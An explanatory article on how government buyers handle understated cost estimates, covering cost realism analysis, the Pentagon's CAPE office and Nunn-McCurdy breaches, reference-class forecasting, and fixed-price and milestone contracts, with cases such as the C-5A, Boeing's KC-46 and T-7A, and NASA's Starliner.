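An independent estimate is a cost forecast from someone who gains nothing from the project's approval. If the buyer relies on that forecast instead of the bidder's figure, the bidder has much less to gain by understating its costs. The buyer then needs a forecaster who is accurate and officials who will use the forecast.

### Recalculating each bid

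Bidders for a cost-plus contract can understate their costs without losing money. US federal buyers must therefore carry out a cost realism analysis before awarding one, checking whether each part of a bidder's estimate is realistic for the work. Under FAR's *15.404-1 Proposal analysis techniques*, they raise or lower the unrealistic parts and recalculate the total. This gives the bidder's probable cost, which the buyer must use to compare bids.

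Suppose two firms bid to develop a radar, with all figures in millions of dollars.

| | Firm A states | Buyer expects from A | Firm B states | Buyer expects from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 40 | 52 | 46 | 48 |
| Materials | 25 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Testing | 8 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Fee | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 79 | 103 | 93 | 95 |

Firm A's bid is 14 lower than Firm B's, but the buyer's engineers think A has allowed too few hours of labour and far too little testing. After they correct both items, B is 8 cheaper.

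The engineers have to estimate what each firm's own plan would cost, using the methods in its technical proposal. If A has invented a quicker way to test radars, they should leave its figure of 8 unchanged. But they may find it hard to tell whether a firm has a clever method or is bluffing.

Cost realism analysis can also fail if the engineers find only part of the understatement. If A's work will really cost 103, A has understated it by 24, and B wins only if the engineers find more than 16 of the 24. If they find only 12, they will put A at 91, and A will win a contract that costs the buyer 8 more than B's would have. An error that affects both firms equally is less serious. Engineers who underestimate every radar by 10 will still rank B first, although they will set the budget too low.

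A losing bidder can protest to GAO, which hears disputes over federal contracts as well as auditing programmes. According to the law firm Cohen Seglias, GAO reviews only whether the buyer's analysis was reasonable and not arbitrary. A bidder therefore can't win a protest just by showing that another estimate was also plausible.

The buyer uses the probable cost to compare bids but awards the contract at the negotiated cost, as the accounting firm Cherry Bekaert points out. If A won on technical merit despite its higher probable cost, the contract might still state a cost of 79. The press could later report an overrun of 24 that the buyer had predicted before signing. A buyer that bases its budget on the contract instead of its own analysis will also run short of money.

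The rules are much weaker for fixed-price bids. The buyer may check whether the price is realistic (a "price realism" check), but FAR mostly limits this to incentive contracts, under which the two sides share overruns. On other fixed-price contracts the check is for exceptional cases, such as when bidders may not fully understand a new requirement. The buyer can treat an unrealistic price as a sign of risk or a reason to doubt that the firm can do the job, but it can't adjust the price, so A's radar bid would stay at 79 if the bids were fixed-price.

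This makes sense if the buyer ends up paying only 79. It gives less protection if A expects to recover the rest through change orders. Ordinary price checks don't help much either, because they are mainly meant to catch overcharging. Under the regulation, the preferred checks are comparing bids with each other or with past prices, and the government's own estimate is a fallback. If every firm has bid 20 percent below cost, comparing their bids won't reveal it. The FAR Council kept the cost realism rules almost word for word in its model text for the rewritten regulation.

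### The Pentagon's independent office

By the time firms bid, the government has usually set a budget, and a low budget can lead to low bids. Gary Payton, who oversaw space programmes for the Air Force, described how this happens in a 2006 presentation called "Nunn-McCurdys Aren't Fun". In his account, officials understate the cost and get a small budget, firms bid below it, and five to ten years later the real cost turns out to be a multiple of the bid. If Payton is right, a realistic government estimate at the start would make it easier for firms to bid honestly.

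The Pentagon's independent estimates come from Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), an office that answers to the defence secretary rather than to the service that wants the weapon. Congress created CAPE in the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009, which also gave it a part in deciding what happens to programmes whose cost growth breaches the limits in the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982.

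The Nunn-McCurdy Act applies to unit cost, which is a programme's total cost divided by the number of weapons. A second measure of unit cost leaves out development. *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, gives the thresholds.

| | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15% | 30% |
| Critical breach | 25% | 50% |

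The original baseline is the first official estimate, and the current baseline is the latest revision. Until 2006 the Pentagon could avoid a breach by revising its estimate. If a missile's unit cost starts at 100, the Pentagon revises the baseline to 130, and the cost then reaches 150, it is only 15 percent above the current baseline. But it is 50 percent above the original one, so it now counts as a critical breach. When Congress added the original baseline to the test, the Pentagon had to reclassify 11 programmes as having significant breaches.

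For a significant breach, the Pentagon only has to report to Congress. After a critical breach, the defence secretary must find the cause and, in consultation with CAPE, estimate the cost of the current programme, of a version with modified requirements, and of the alternatives. Since 2009 the law has required the secretary to end the programme unless he certifies, among other things, that the weapon is essential to national security and that CAPE considers the new estimate reasonable. If he does, the Pentagon must restructure the programme and approve it again, as it is doing with Sentinel.

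Termination is the legal default, but it is rare in practice. The Congressional Research Service counted 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015 and named three, or one in eight, after which the Pentagon ended the programme: an Army reconnaissance helicopter, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a family of vehicle radios. Termination is also rare after repeated breaches. Of the 47 programmes that breached a threshold between 1997 and about 2010, 18 did so more than once, according to the journalist Jared Serbu, and a missile-warning satellite programme did so four times. GAO could identify only one that the Pentagon cancelled because of repeated breaches, though the Pentagon also ended others over cost without being forced to.

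One reason is that breaches often come late. In 1981 Senator John Tower compared reports on past cost growth to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". Of the 37 breaches of both kinds from 2007 to 2015, 20 came after production had started. By then the Pentagon has already paid for development, which favours continuing the programme.

### Did the 2009 act help?

The Pentagon averaged about 5.7 Nunn-McCurdy breaches a year in the 13 years from 1997, but only 2.4 a year in the ten years from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). Better cost estimates under the 2009 act may be part of the reason, but the Pentagon also started fewer programmes and had already cancelled some of the worst ones. Few analysts credit the Nunn-McCurdy Act itself for the decline.

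The number of breaches is also an imperfect measure of bad estimates. The Air Force halved its order for a small guided bomb because it expected to need fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the programme's fixed costs were spread over fewer bombs, so the official unit cost rose 17 percent and caused a breach. Conversely, the Marine Corps reportedly cut a planned helicopter purchase from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach. The first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had each grown in cost by more than 20 percent by 2016 without causing a breach, because the legal threshold applied to the whole class of ships.

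The law may not cover some expensive programmes. It applies only to the largest acquisition category, and the Pentagon now plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 programmes in a separate fast track meant to take no more than five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this track between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, which makes cost and schedule hard to predict.

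CAPE's estimates are useful only if they come closer to the final cost than the services' own estimates do. A fair test would compare both with the final cost of the same weapon in the same quantity. The Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System, 2015 Annual Report* (2015) acknowledges that existing records make it hard to separate cost growth caused by optimism from cost growth caused by sensible design changes. If the Air Force adds a larger engine after approval, CAPE's estimate for the original aircraft will look too low even if it was right.

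CAPE has at least shown that it will contradict a programme. In 2010 a programme to destroy chemical weapons reported a significant breach to Congress. The Pentagon's head of procurement asked CAPE to investigate, and CAPE found that the breach was critical. However, one correction after the event is weak evidence of how well the office forecasts.

There is better evidence that estimates depend on how much money is available. Research summarised by the Department of Defense found that unit costs grew by about 30 percent in programmes that set their baseline when budgets were tight, and by about 10 percent in the others. An engineer's honest estimate of a radar shouldn't depend on the defence budget. Pressure to make the programme fit the budget would explain the difference, but so would the selection effect, which is stronger when money is short. The department says it does not yet understand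 the causes.

Cost estimates for major weapons still tend to rise. In GAO's 2026 review, 46 of 72 programmes reported increases totalling $122 billion, while 16 reported decreases totalling $47 billion, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). Some of the increases may reflect larger orders rather than underestimated costs.

Re-estimating a programme properly can also take years. According to Defense Daily's *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer*, General White told a Senate subcommittee that the new cost estimate for Sentinel would be complete in the summer of 2026. That would be about two and a half years after the breach.

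### Forecasting from finished projects

Reference-class forecasting predicts a project's overrun from those of similar projects instead of from detailed engineering. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects, lists their overruns, decides what risk of overrun is acceptable, and adds the matching percentage to the new project's estimate. British officials call this addition an optimism-bias uplift.

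Suppose a city's engineers estimate that a metro line will cost $200 million. Ten similar lines overran their approval estimates by −5, 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 90 and 150 percent. If the city accepts a 20 percent risk of going over budget, it needs to add 60 percent to the estimate, the uplift that would have covered eight of the ten lines.

| Acceptable risk of overrun | Uplift | Budget |
|---|---|---|
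| 50% | 20% | $240 million |
| 20% | 60% | $320 million |
| 10% | 90% | $380 million |

The average overrun in this class is 40 percent. This is twice the uplift that would have covered half of the lines, mainly because one very bad project raises the average. A government building 50 such lines should expect to spend an average of $280 million on each, or $14 billion in total. Budgeting $320 million for every line would tie up an extra $2 billion.

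An uplift has to match the stage at which the estimate was made. On the averages in the 2009 British defence review, a ship forecast at £500 million at Initial Gate would end up costing £710 million, while one forecast at the same figure at Main Gate would end up costing about £560 million. An uplift based on a small class of projects is also unreliable. Using only the 15 projects whose costs the review could follow from start to finish would reduce the £710 million to £665 million.

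The method works whether past estimators lied or were mistaken, so a buyer can use it without settling the dispute over what causes overruns. It also accounts for governments' tendency to choose projects with underestimated costs, because the past projects used for comparison were selected the same way.

But a uniform uplift doesn't help a buyer choose between bids. If two firms bid 80 and 95 for the same road and the buyer adds 40 percent to each, the bids become 112 and 133, and the first firm still wins. Cost realism analysis can reverse the ranking because the buyer checks each bid for understated costs. Reference-class forecasting is more useful earlier, when a government is deciding whether to build the road. It can also help during construction. Flyvbjerg and others used it on a half-built high-speed railway in Hong Kong to judge whether the remaining budget would be enough.

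Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend forecasting from past projects because conventional estimates have been inaccurate and biased for a century. That is a good reason to distrust conventional estimates, but it doesn't show how well the alternative works. A direct test would compare these forecasts with final costs, ideally in an agency that switched methods while building the same kinds of project. Even then, a smaller reported overrun wouldn't show that the projects cost less, because the agency might only have set larger budgets.

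### Ways around an uplift

A promoter who chooses the class of past projects used for comparison can influence the forecast. In the Aalborg data, rail projects overran by an average of 45 percent and roads by 20 percent. The promoter of a guided busway, which resembles both, would naturally compare it to a road because that predicts a smaller overrun. The obvious safeguard is to have someone else choose the class before seeing how it affects the budget. Outsiders should also be able to inspect the data, which they can't easily do with the Aalborg collection.

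Promoters can also lower their estimates to offset an expected uplift. Suppose a project will really cost 140, and the government adds 40 percent to every estimate and rejects anything above 120. It would reject an honest estimate even without the uplift. A promoter who knows the rule can state 85 instead, and the government will approve a budget of 119. The project then overruns the promoter's figure by 65 percent. If the government raises its uplift to 65 percent in response, the next promoter can state 72. A larger uplift can't prevent this as long as the promoter controls the estimate it is applied to, so the government also needs an independent estimate of the base cost.

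The extra money may also be spent simply because it is available. If contractors know that a $200 million metro line has a budget of $320 million, they have less reason to bid low and more reason to expect generous change orders. A finance ministry can hold the extra $120 million and make the project's managers apply for it. The Pentagon has tried a related approach called "should cost", which requires managers to look for savings and set targets for them instead of just staying within budget. In 2015 the Pentagon thought managers were adopting this approach, but it was judging its own initiative.

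Forecasting from past projects is hardest for new kinds of work, which have no close precedents. The Sentinel program combines a new missile with the replacement of more than 600 facilities across five states, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026). A forecaster could take one uplift from earlier missiles and another from large military construction projects, but neither class would include the cost of redesigning hundreds of buildings because the missile had changed.

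A broader class contains more projects, but they resemble the new one less. It may also miss the worst outcomes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe overruns as fat-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Adding the Aalborg average for railways to California's 2008 estimate of $33 billion gives about $48 billion, less than half of the current estimate. Some of that gap is inflation, which the Aalborg figures exclude, and an average does not cover the worst cases. Even so, a forecaster who had used the right class in 2008 would probably have set the budget far too low.

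## Fixed-price development contracts and their losses

A buyer who can't forecast the cost of a new weapon can try to shift the risk of overruns to the contractor by agreeing to a fixed price. In theory, the buyer then doesn't need to know whether the bid is honest, because a low bid hurts only the bidder.

A firm can escape the loss through change orders, profitable follow-on work, or a rescue by the buyer. Suppose a firm expects a job to cost 100 and believes that the buyer will cover any loss beyond 20 to keep it from stopping work. The firm then expects to lose 20 whether it bids 80 or 50, but the bid of 50 is more likely to win.

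### Total package procurement

The Pentagon's most ambitious test of the theory was total package procurement, a 1960s method that fixed development and production prices together at the start. Lockheed won such a contract for the C-5A transport aircraft in 1965 with the lowest price, although the Air Force's evaluators preferred Boeing's design. The contract covered a first batch of 58 aircraft and an option on 57 more. Pricing aircraft so far ahead was risky for both sides, so the contract included a repricing formula that would steeply raise the price of the second batch if the first cost much more than its target.

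In a simplified version of such a contract, each batch has a target of 100, and every unit spent on the first batch beyond 130 adds 1.5 to the price of the second. If the first batch costs 150, the 20 spent above 130 adds 30 to the second batch's price. The clause is meant to protect the contractor from bad luck, but once costs pass 130, the contractor gains by spending more, provided the buyer takes up its option.

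The C-5A's costs rose far above the target. In 1968 an Air Force cost analyst, Ernest Fitzgerald, told Congress that the overrun could reach $2 billion. The Air Force then cut its order to 81 aircraft. Lockheed could recover some of the overrun only on the second batch, which now had just 23 aircraft.

Lockheed also built the Navy's submarine-launched missiles, so its bankruptcy would have damaged more than one programme. The 1971 settlement, under which Lockheed accepted a loss of $200 million, turned the C-5A into a cost-plus contract, and the Air Force paid the rest of the overrun. Congress separately guaranteed $250 million of bank loans to the company, a measure that passed the Senate by one vote. (The immediate threat to Lockheed came from its new airliner, whose engine maker, Rolls-Royce, had gone bankrupt.)

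Litton, a conglomerate with a new shipyard in Mississippi, signed a similar contract in 1969 for nine amphibious assault ships. The Navy later cut the order to five. Litton blamed the Navy for much of the overrun and eventually claimed about $1.1 billion. They settled in 1978, with the Navy paying $447 million more and Litton accepting a loss of $200 million. The claims may have had some merit, since the Navy had changed the order. But a contractor facing a ruinous loss has every reason to look for such claims, and a buyer still waiting for its ships has reason to settle.

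By then the Pentagon had dropped the method. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary from 1969, thought it unreasonable to fix production prices for weapons that nobody had yet designed in detail. He preferred to build and test prototypes first, and to use cost-plus contracts where the technical risk was high.

### The A-12 and a refusal to pay

Fixed-price development came back in the 1980s. In 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a contract to develop the A-12, a stealthy attack aircraft for its carriers, with a price ceiling of about $4.8 billion. Within three years the aircraft was late and overweight, and the two firms, expecting to exceed the ceiling by a wide margin, asked for relief. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, refused a bailout and cancelled the programme in January 1991.

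According to Boeing's *Form 10-K* (2026), when the US government ends a contract because the contractor defaulted, it generally pays only for work it has accepted. It can also charge the contractor for the extra cost of buying the same items elsewhere. But the A-12 contractors argued that they had not defaulted, and the case went through the courts for 23 years. The government had demanded the return of about $1.35 billion but settled in 2014 for aircraft and credits worth $400 million.

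Cheney's decision to cancel showed other contractors that the Pentagon might not rescue them. But the Navy had spent more than $2 billion and had no aircraft. Costs like that make it hard for a buyer to threaten cancellation convincingly, especially when it needs the weapon soon.

### Losses that Boeing expected

Buyers rarely see a bidder's internal estimate, but accounting rules sometimes reveal it. When a listed American company expects to lose money on a contract, it must immediately record the whole loss, which accountants call a reach-forward loss.

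Boeing won two fixed-price competitions in the third quarter of 2018 and immediately recorded losses on both. Boeing's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports losses of $291 million on the MQ-25, a Navy refuelling drone, and $400 million on the T-7A, an Air Force training jet. The fixed development price is $890 million for the MQ-25, including aircraft added since the award, and $860 million for the T-7A. This is unusually direct evidence of deliberate underbidding. Boeing had not had time to run into trouble with either aircraft, so it must have known when it bid that its prices probably wouldn't cover its costs.

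The Air Force had expected the whole T-7A programme to cost up to $19.7 billion, but announced a price of up to $9.2 billion. A gap that large should make any buyer suspicious, although part of it may come from new digital design methods that Boeing believed would make the aircraft cheaper to build.

Boeing apparently saw these losses as an investment. It had won its contracts with "lowball bids", according to Defense One's *Boeing’s defense unit to eat $1.7 billion in fourth quarter*, and expected to lose money on early production and profit later. This matches the buy-in calculation described earlier, with about 350 aircraft for the Air Force and possible exports to make up for a $400 million loss.

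But Boeing badly underestimated the loss. It added $900 million to its T-7A losses in the third quarter of 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *Boeing’s defense unit logs massive $2 billion in losses for third quarter*, and Defense One reported another $500 million in the fourth. With the loss at award, the total is at least $1.8 billion. Boeing attributed both charges to higher estimated costs for production from 2026 onwards, the stage when it was supposed to start recovering its money. Like total package procurement, the contract included production options, so Boeing couldn't simply raise its prices when costs went up.

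Boeing's contract for the VC-25B, the replacement for Air Force One, shows that a firm can agree to a bad price without any rival. The Air Force chose Boeing's 747 without a competition, and President Trump had publicly attacked the cost before the two sides agreed on a price in 2018. Boeing had already lost more than $2 billion on the two aircraft before it recorded further losses of $60 million in 2025 and $280 million in the second quarter of 2026. It attributes the latest loss to the cost of structural work, wiring and certification. Political pressure on a company that depends on the government might explain these losses, but the winner's curse can't, because there were no competing bidders.

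### What the KC-46 has cost Boeing

Boeing's largest loss is on the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker based on its 767 airliner. Boeing won the contract in 2011 with a bid about a tenth lower than that of its European rival, EADS. According to Boeing, the contract covered development and four aircraft, with priced options for 179 more in 13 annual lots.

In January 2026 Boeing announced another charge, of $565 million, on the KC-46 tanker. Breaking Defense's *Boeing runs up fresh $565M loss on KC-46 tanker* put Boeing's total losses on the program at more than $7 billion, Defense News put them at more than $8 billion, and Everstine's *Boeing Reports New KC-46 Charge* put the overrun at $9.55 billion.

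The figures are consistent if the lower ones are out of date. Boeing's filing reports 2025 losses of $714 million, so $149 million came before the fourth quarter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Boeing Takes First KC-46 Charge Since 2024* gives $661 million for the third quarter of 2024, and Defense One gives about $800 million for the fourth. Subtracting these charges one at a time from $9.55 billion gives the following totals.

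| Period | Loss added ($ billion) | Total at the end ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| To mid-2024 | | 7.4 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 0.66 | 8.0 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 0.80 | 8.8 |
| First three quarters of 2025 | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.57 | 9.55 |

Losses had passed $7 billion by mid-2024 and $8 billion a few months later. The best estimate for the end of 2025 is about $9.6 billion. The total could be $9.7 billion, because Everstine described the January charge as the first of the year and may have left out the earlier $149 million.

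Only part of Boeing's loss was a development overrun, although press reports often describe all of it that way. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, said that most of the January charge came from the cost of building the 767. Boeing blamed the third-quarter 2024 charge on a machinists' strike and its decision to stop making the 767 freighter, neither of which has much to do with how honestly it bid in 2011.

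The development contract and the production lots ordered by mid-2026 came to about $33 billion, so the loss equals about 29 percent of the price. That is much more than the gap between the two bids. Boeing would probably have lost money even at EADS's price, which suggests that it misjudged the cost as well as bidding aggressively.

Boeing's results have improved since then. Revised estimates on all its long-term contracts cut earnings by $6.6 billion in 2024 and $1.4 billion in 2025, according to Boeing. Defense Daily's *Boeing Narrows Losses In First Quarter On Strong Defense Showing* reported no charges in the first quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, Boeing (2026) announced no new charge on any of these four aircraft and a defence profit margin of 6.2 percent. But $252 million of the defence unit's $492 million in earnings came from selling a research laboratory, and without that sale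 the margin would have been about 3 percent.

### What the buyer still paid for

The fixed price has saved the Air Force from paying most of the $9.6 billion, as it would have had to under a cost-plus contract. But it only protects the buyer from the cost of the contractor's mistakes, not from delays or an unfinished aircraft that doesn't work.

Boeing delivered the first KC-46 in 2019, eight years after the award. Its crews refuel other aircraft using cameras and screens, and the camera system has never worked properly. *Final KC-46 Tankers Under Original Contract With Boeing Ordered By USAF* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that a replacement was due from October 2025 but has slipped into 2028. The refuelling boom is also too stiff for some aircraft, notably the A-10 attack jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports fuel leaks and a three-month halt to deliveries in 2025 because of cracks.

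The other programmes are late too. The first presidential aircraft was due in 2024 and is now expected in 2028, according to Oman Observer's *Boeing reports loss on $280 million hit to Air Force One program* (2026). The MQ-25 made its first flight in the second quarter of 2026, almost eight years after the contract award. The Air Force authorised the first 14 production T-7As in the same quarter.

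A fixed price may even make delays worse. A contractor that loses money on every extra engineer may prefer to finish late with a small team, unless the penalty for lateness exceeds the saving. Weapons built under cost-plus contracts are often years late as well, so there is no good comparison for testing this.

The buyer can also relax the terms. In July 2026 Boeing expected to agree a new schedule and adjusted requirements for the presidential aircraft. The Air Force will complete the certification instead of the civil aviation regulator, according to AirInsight's *Boeing loss doesn’t tell the full story* (2026). A lower requirement can be worth as much to the contractor as a higher price, and it doesn't appear in any measure of cost overrun.

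### Repricing the next order

In November 2026, the Air Force placed a $2.82 billion order for the last 15 tankers under the 2011 contract (Singsit, 2026, *Boeing wins $2.8bn US Air Force order for 15 KC-46A tankers*). It plans to buy 75 more from Boeing without a competition. Ortberg called the existing deal "a bad contract for the last decade" and said Boeing wanted the next one to be fair and profitable.

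A higher price for the new tankers would not necessarily make up for Boeing's past losses. To recover $9.6 billion from 75 tankers, Boeing would have to earn an extra $128 million on each. The latest ones cost the Air Force about $188 million apiece, so the price would have to rise by 68 percent, which is hard to imagine. Boeing could more plausibly ask for its actual costs and a normal profit. If that added $20 million to each tanker, the Air Force would pay $1.5 billion more for the new order, but would still have gained from the old one.

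The Air Force has nevertheless lost the chance to compare Boeing's true price with a competitor's. When it chose between Boeing and EADS in 2011, Boeing's bid was far below what its costs turned out to be. The Air Force now knows more about those costs, but switching would be expensive because it already has a large fleet of KC-46s, with the crews and spare parts to match. It still has some bargaining power, because it has said it won't complete the deal until Boeing finishes the new vision system and fixes other defects, according to Trevithick.

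### Firms that won't bid

If contractors learn to bid honestly from a run of losses on fixed-price contracts, their bids should rise, but they may also stop bidding. Northrop led the only rival team for the A-12, but it didn't submit a final fixed-price offer. It also withdrew from the MQ-25 competition in 2017, and its then chief executive, Wes Bush, told investors that winning was pointless if the company couldn't deliver under the terms. In 2023 Boeing's finance chief, Brian West, said that Boeing had signed no new fixed-price development contracts and didn't intend to.

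Euske and Wang warn that a cautious firm may refuse a take-it-or-leave-it price even when the work is essential to the country. A fixed price is meant to deter unrealistically low bids, but it can attract them, because firms that have estimated the cost carefully are more likely to refuse. The buyer then has to choose among firms that are more optimistic, more desperate for work or more confident of a rescue.

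American policy has never settled on one type of contract for development work. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long advised that cost-plus contracts are usually appropriate for research and development. A 2006 law required the Pentagon to match the contract type to each programme's risk, and to explain in writing why any programme was too difficult for a fixed price. In 2010 the Pentagon began encouraging contracts under which it shares overruns with the contractor up to a ceiling, above which the contractor pays everything. The KC-46 development contract has such a ceiling, at $4.9 billion.

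### When a fixed price deters a low bid

A fixed price works best when the technology is settled, because a firm can then predict how much it would lose by bidding low and be deterred by that loss. Boeing's T-7A bid was deliberately low by about $400 million, but Boeing has lost more than four times that amount on the contract, so it couldn't have been deterred by most of the loss. The technology may be unsettled even when a weapon is based on an existing product. The 767 had been flying for almost 30 years when Boeing won the contract for a tanker based on it, but the tanker's camera system was new.

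A fixed-price contract works only if the bidder can pay for the overruns. Boeing survived its losses partly because it has a large airliner business and investors willing to support it. Even so, its liabilities exceeded its assets by $3.9 billion at the start of 2025, mostly because of problems elsewhere in the company. A smaller firm with Boeing's tanker contract would probably have gone bankrupt, and the Air Force would have had to choose between rescuing the company and letting it fail, as it did with Lockheed in 1971.

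Finally, the firm has to believe that the buyer won't rescue it. The buyer can make this more credible by keeping a second supplier or by ensuring it can manage without the weapon for a few years. The buyer also needs to know who caused an overrun, since a contractor will try to blame the buyer's changes, as Litton did. France applies what Euske and Wang call a "responsibility principle": the side that causes an overrun pays for it. This depends on government engineers who can tell which side was responsible, and Euske and Wang doubt that the United States could copy it.

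These conditions are most likely to hold when a buyer orders more of something that a solvent firm has already built. But then the buyer can also look up what the last one cost, so it has less need for a fixed price to expose a low bid.

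## NASA's milestone contracts compared with cost-plus programs

NASA has agreed fixed prices for several spacecraft that nobody had built yet. To limit its risk, it divided each price into instalments and paid each one only when the firm passed a test or review, called a milestone. A firm that has promised too much should eventually fail a milestone, and NASA can then stop paying.

### Cargo ships for the space station

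NASA first relied on this method in 2006, in its Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) programme, which developed cargo ships for the International Space Station. It budgeted $500 million in seed money, and the companies had to find the rest themselves, according to GAO's *Commercial Partners Are Making Progress, but Face Aggressive Schedules* (2009). SpaceX, then a young rocket company, completed 40 milestones by August 2012 and received $396 million (Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues, *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned*, 2013). That averages about $10 million a milestone, so NASA risked little money on a typical test.

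One of the first two partners, Rocketplane Kistler, couldn't raise the private money it had promised. NASA ended the agreement in 2007, after about a year, having paid roughly $32 million. It then brought in Orbital Sciences, which also later delivered cargo.

COTS covered only development. NASA bought the deliveries separately, starting with 31 missions for $5.9 billion, according to its inspector general. A firm could therefore accept a loss on development and hope to recover it on later flights, as weapons makers do. But NASA had two suppliers for those flights, which limited what either could charge.

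### What milestones do to a low bid

Suppose a firm agrees to develop a capsule for 100 but knows that the work will cost 150. The first two of the five stages are design reviews, which cost the firm 15 each. The last three are building the capsule, testing it on the ground and flying it, which cost 40 each. If the firm finishes, it expects to make 70 on later flights, so the buy-in is worth 20 overall.

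After the second stage, the firm can still walk away. Whether it does so depends on how the buyer has divided the 100.

| Payments for the five stages | Buyer has paid after two stages | Firm's gain so far | Firm's further gain if it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 26, 27, 27 | 20 | −10 | +30 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 40 | +10 | +10 |
| 35, 35, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | +40 | −20 |

On the last schedule, the firm does best by collecting 70 for two design reviews and then leaving. The buyer is safer holding back most of the money for the expensive stages, but a small firm may then struggle to finance the work.

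Firms can sometimes influence the milestones. NASA OIG reported that in an early phase of NASA's later programme for carrying astronauts, the companies set the criteria for passing their own design reviews, subject to NASA's agreement. A firm in that position can make the early milestones easy, much as a road builder raises its price on the items it expects to be paid for.

A milestone also exposes only the problems it tests for. A firm whose engines will overheat in orbit may pass every design review and collect most of its money before anyone finds out.

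### What Falcon 9 would have cost

SpaceX developed a new rocket, Falcon 9, to launch its cargo ship. NASA later used a cost model to estimate that the rocket would have cost $4.0 billion under a traditional NASA approach and $1.7 billion under a more commercial one (*Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates*, NASA, 2011). SpaceX reported spending about $300 million on it, plus $90 million on an earlier, smaller rocket.

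Only part of the tenfold difference between $4.0 billion and $390 million can come from the milestone contract, though people often cite all of it as the saving. The $4.0 billion is a model's prediction for a rocket that NASA never tried to build. The model was also wrong by a factor of more than four when its users set it to assume a commercial approach. Either it overestimates costs generally, or SpaceX was much cheaper than a typical commercial firm would have been, and either would account for some of the difference.

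### Two firms with the same kind of contract

NASA's Commercial Crew programme is a better comparison because two firms had to do much the same job under the same kind of contract. In 2014 NASA agreed fixed prices with Boeing and SpaceX to develop capsules and carry astronauts to the space station. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* lists the awards, and Space Daily's *Audit criticizes NASA for payments to Boeing in human spaceflight program* quotes the estimates per seat from a 2019 audit.

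| | SpaceX (Crew Dragon) | Boeing (Starliner) |
|---|---|---|
| Award in 2014 | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Estimated cost per seat, with four astronauts | $55 million | $90 million |
| Original target for certification | 2017 | 2017 |
| Certified to carry astronauts | 2020 | Not yet |
| Crewed missions by June 2026 | 12 | 1 test flight |

Boeing said that its cost per seat was "significantly less" than $90 million but wouldn't give a figure, according to Space Daily's *NASA overpaid Boeing by hundreds of millions of dollars*. NASA had paid Russia as much as $90 million a seat.

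SpaceX delivered, though three years late. It had asked for 38 percent less than Boeing and had never flown a person, so a buyer worried about low-balling might have distrusted it. NASA OIG found that NASA trusted Boeing too much because of its long experience in spaceflight and accepted unrealistic schedules from it. If NASA had chosen only Boeing in 2014, it would still be buying seats from Russia.

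### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner failed to reach the space station on its first uncrewed test flight in 2019, but its second succeeded in 2022. In June 2024 it carried two astronauts to the station, but five thrusters failed on the approach and helium leaked from seven of the eight manifolds in its service module, according to Spaceflight Now (2026). NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

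Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on Starliner, according to the blogger Robert Zimmerman (Zimmerman, *NASA’s IG*, 2026). If that is right, the work has cost Boeing about 50% more than the original award. The loss built up over years of failed tests, so it doesn't show that Boeing underbid on purpose. On the T-7A and MQ-25, by contrast, Boeing recorded some of its losses as soon as it won the contracts.

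NASA agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million above its fixed prices, partly because it feared an 18-month gap in flights to the station. Under a fixed-price contract, Boeing should have paid for its own delays. It had contributed to the risk of a gap by finishing a design review 13 months late, but NASA wanted to keep it in the programme as the second supplier, according to BloombergQuint's *NASA Faulted for ‘Unnecessary’ $287.2 Million Boeing Payment*. The inspector general judged at least $187 million of the increase unnecessary, *Regular Crew Launches by SpaceX, Boeing Likely Won't Start Until Summer 2020* reported. NASA hadn't asked SpaceX whether it could fill the gap. Boeing replied that the price came from "fair and open negotiations" and gave NASA extra flexibility.

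NASA's wish for a second supplier may also have affected safety. In February 2026 it released an independent investigation of the 2024 Starliner flight and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category. The investigators blamed Boeing's engineering, but they also found that NASA's hands-off approach had left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify the capsule. NASA's desire to keep two suppliers had influenced how it judged the risks, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds", The Space Review reported.

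Milestone contracts are cheap for the buyer to run partly because it supervises the work less closely. This is a serious problem when someone has to decide whether the firm has passed a milestone. NASA, for example, had a contractual right to see Boeing's flight-simulator data but didn't use it.

### Keeping the second supplier

NASA has changed its plans for Starliner several times since the investigators finished their report. In November 2025 it cut its firm order from six flights to four, with the next one carrying only cargo. In May 2026 it said it would buy six more crewed flights from SpaceX. A month later the inspector general questioned $127.9 million that NASA had paid Boeing, because the agency had authorised Starliner flights that might never take place. NASA agreed to delay further payments until it had certified the capsule, according to *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under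 an even bigger microscope* (2026). Zimmerman concluded that Boeing was probably finished in human spaceflight.

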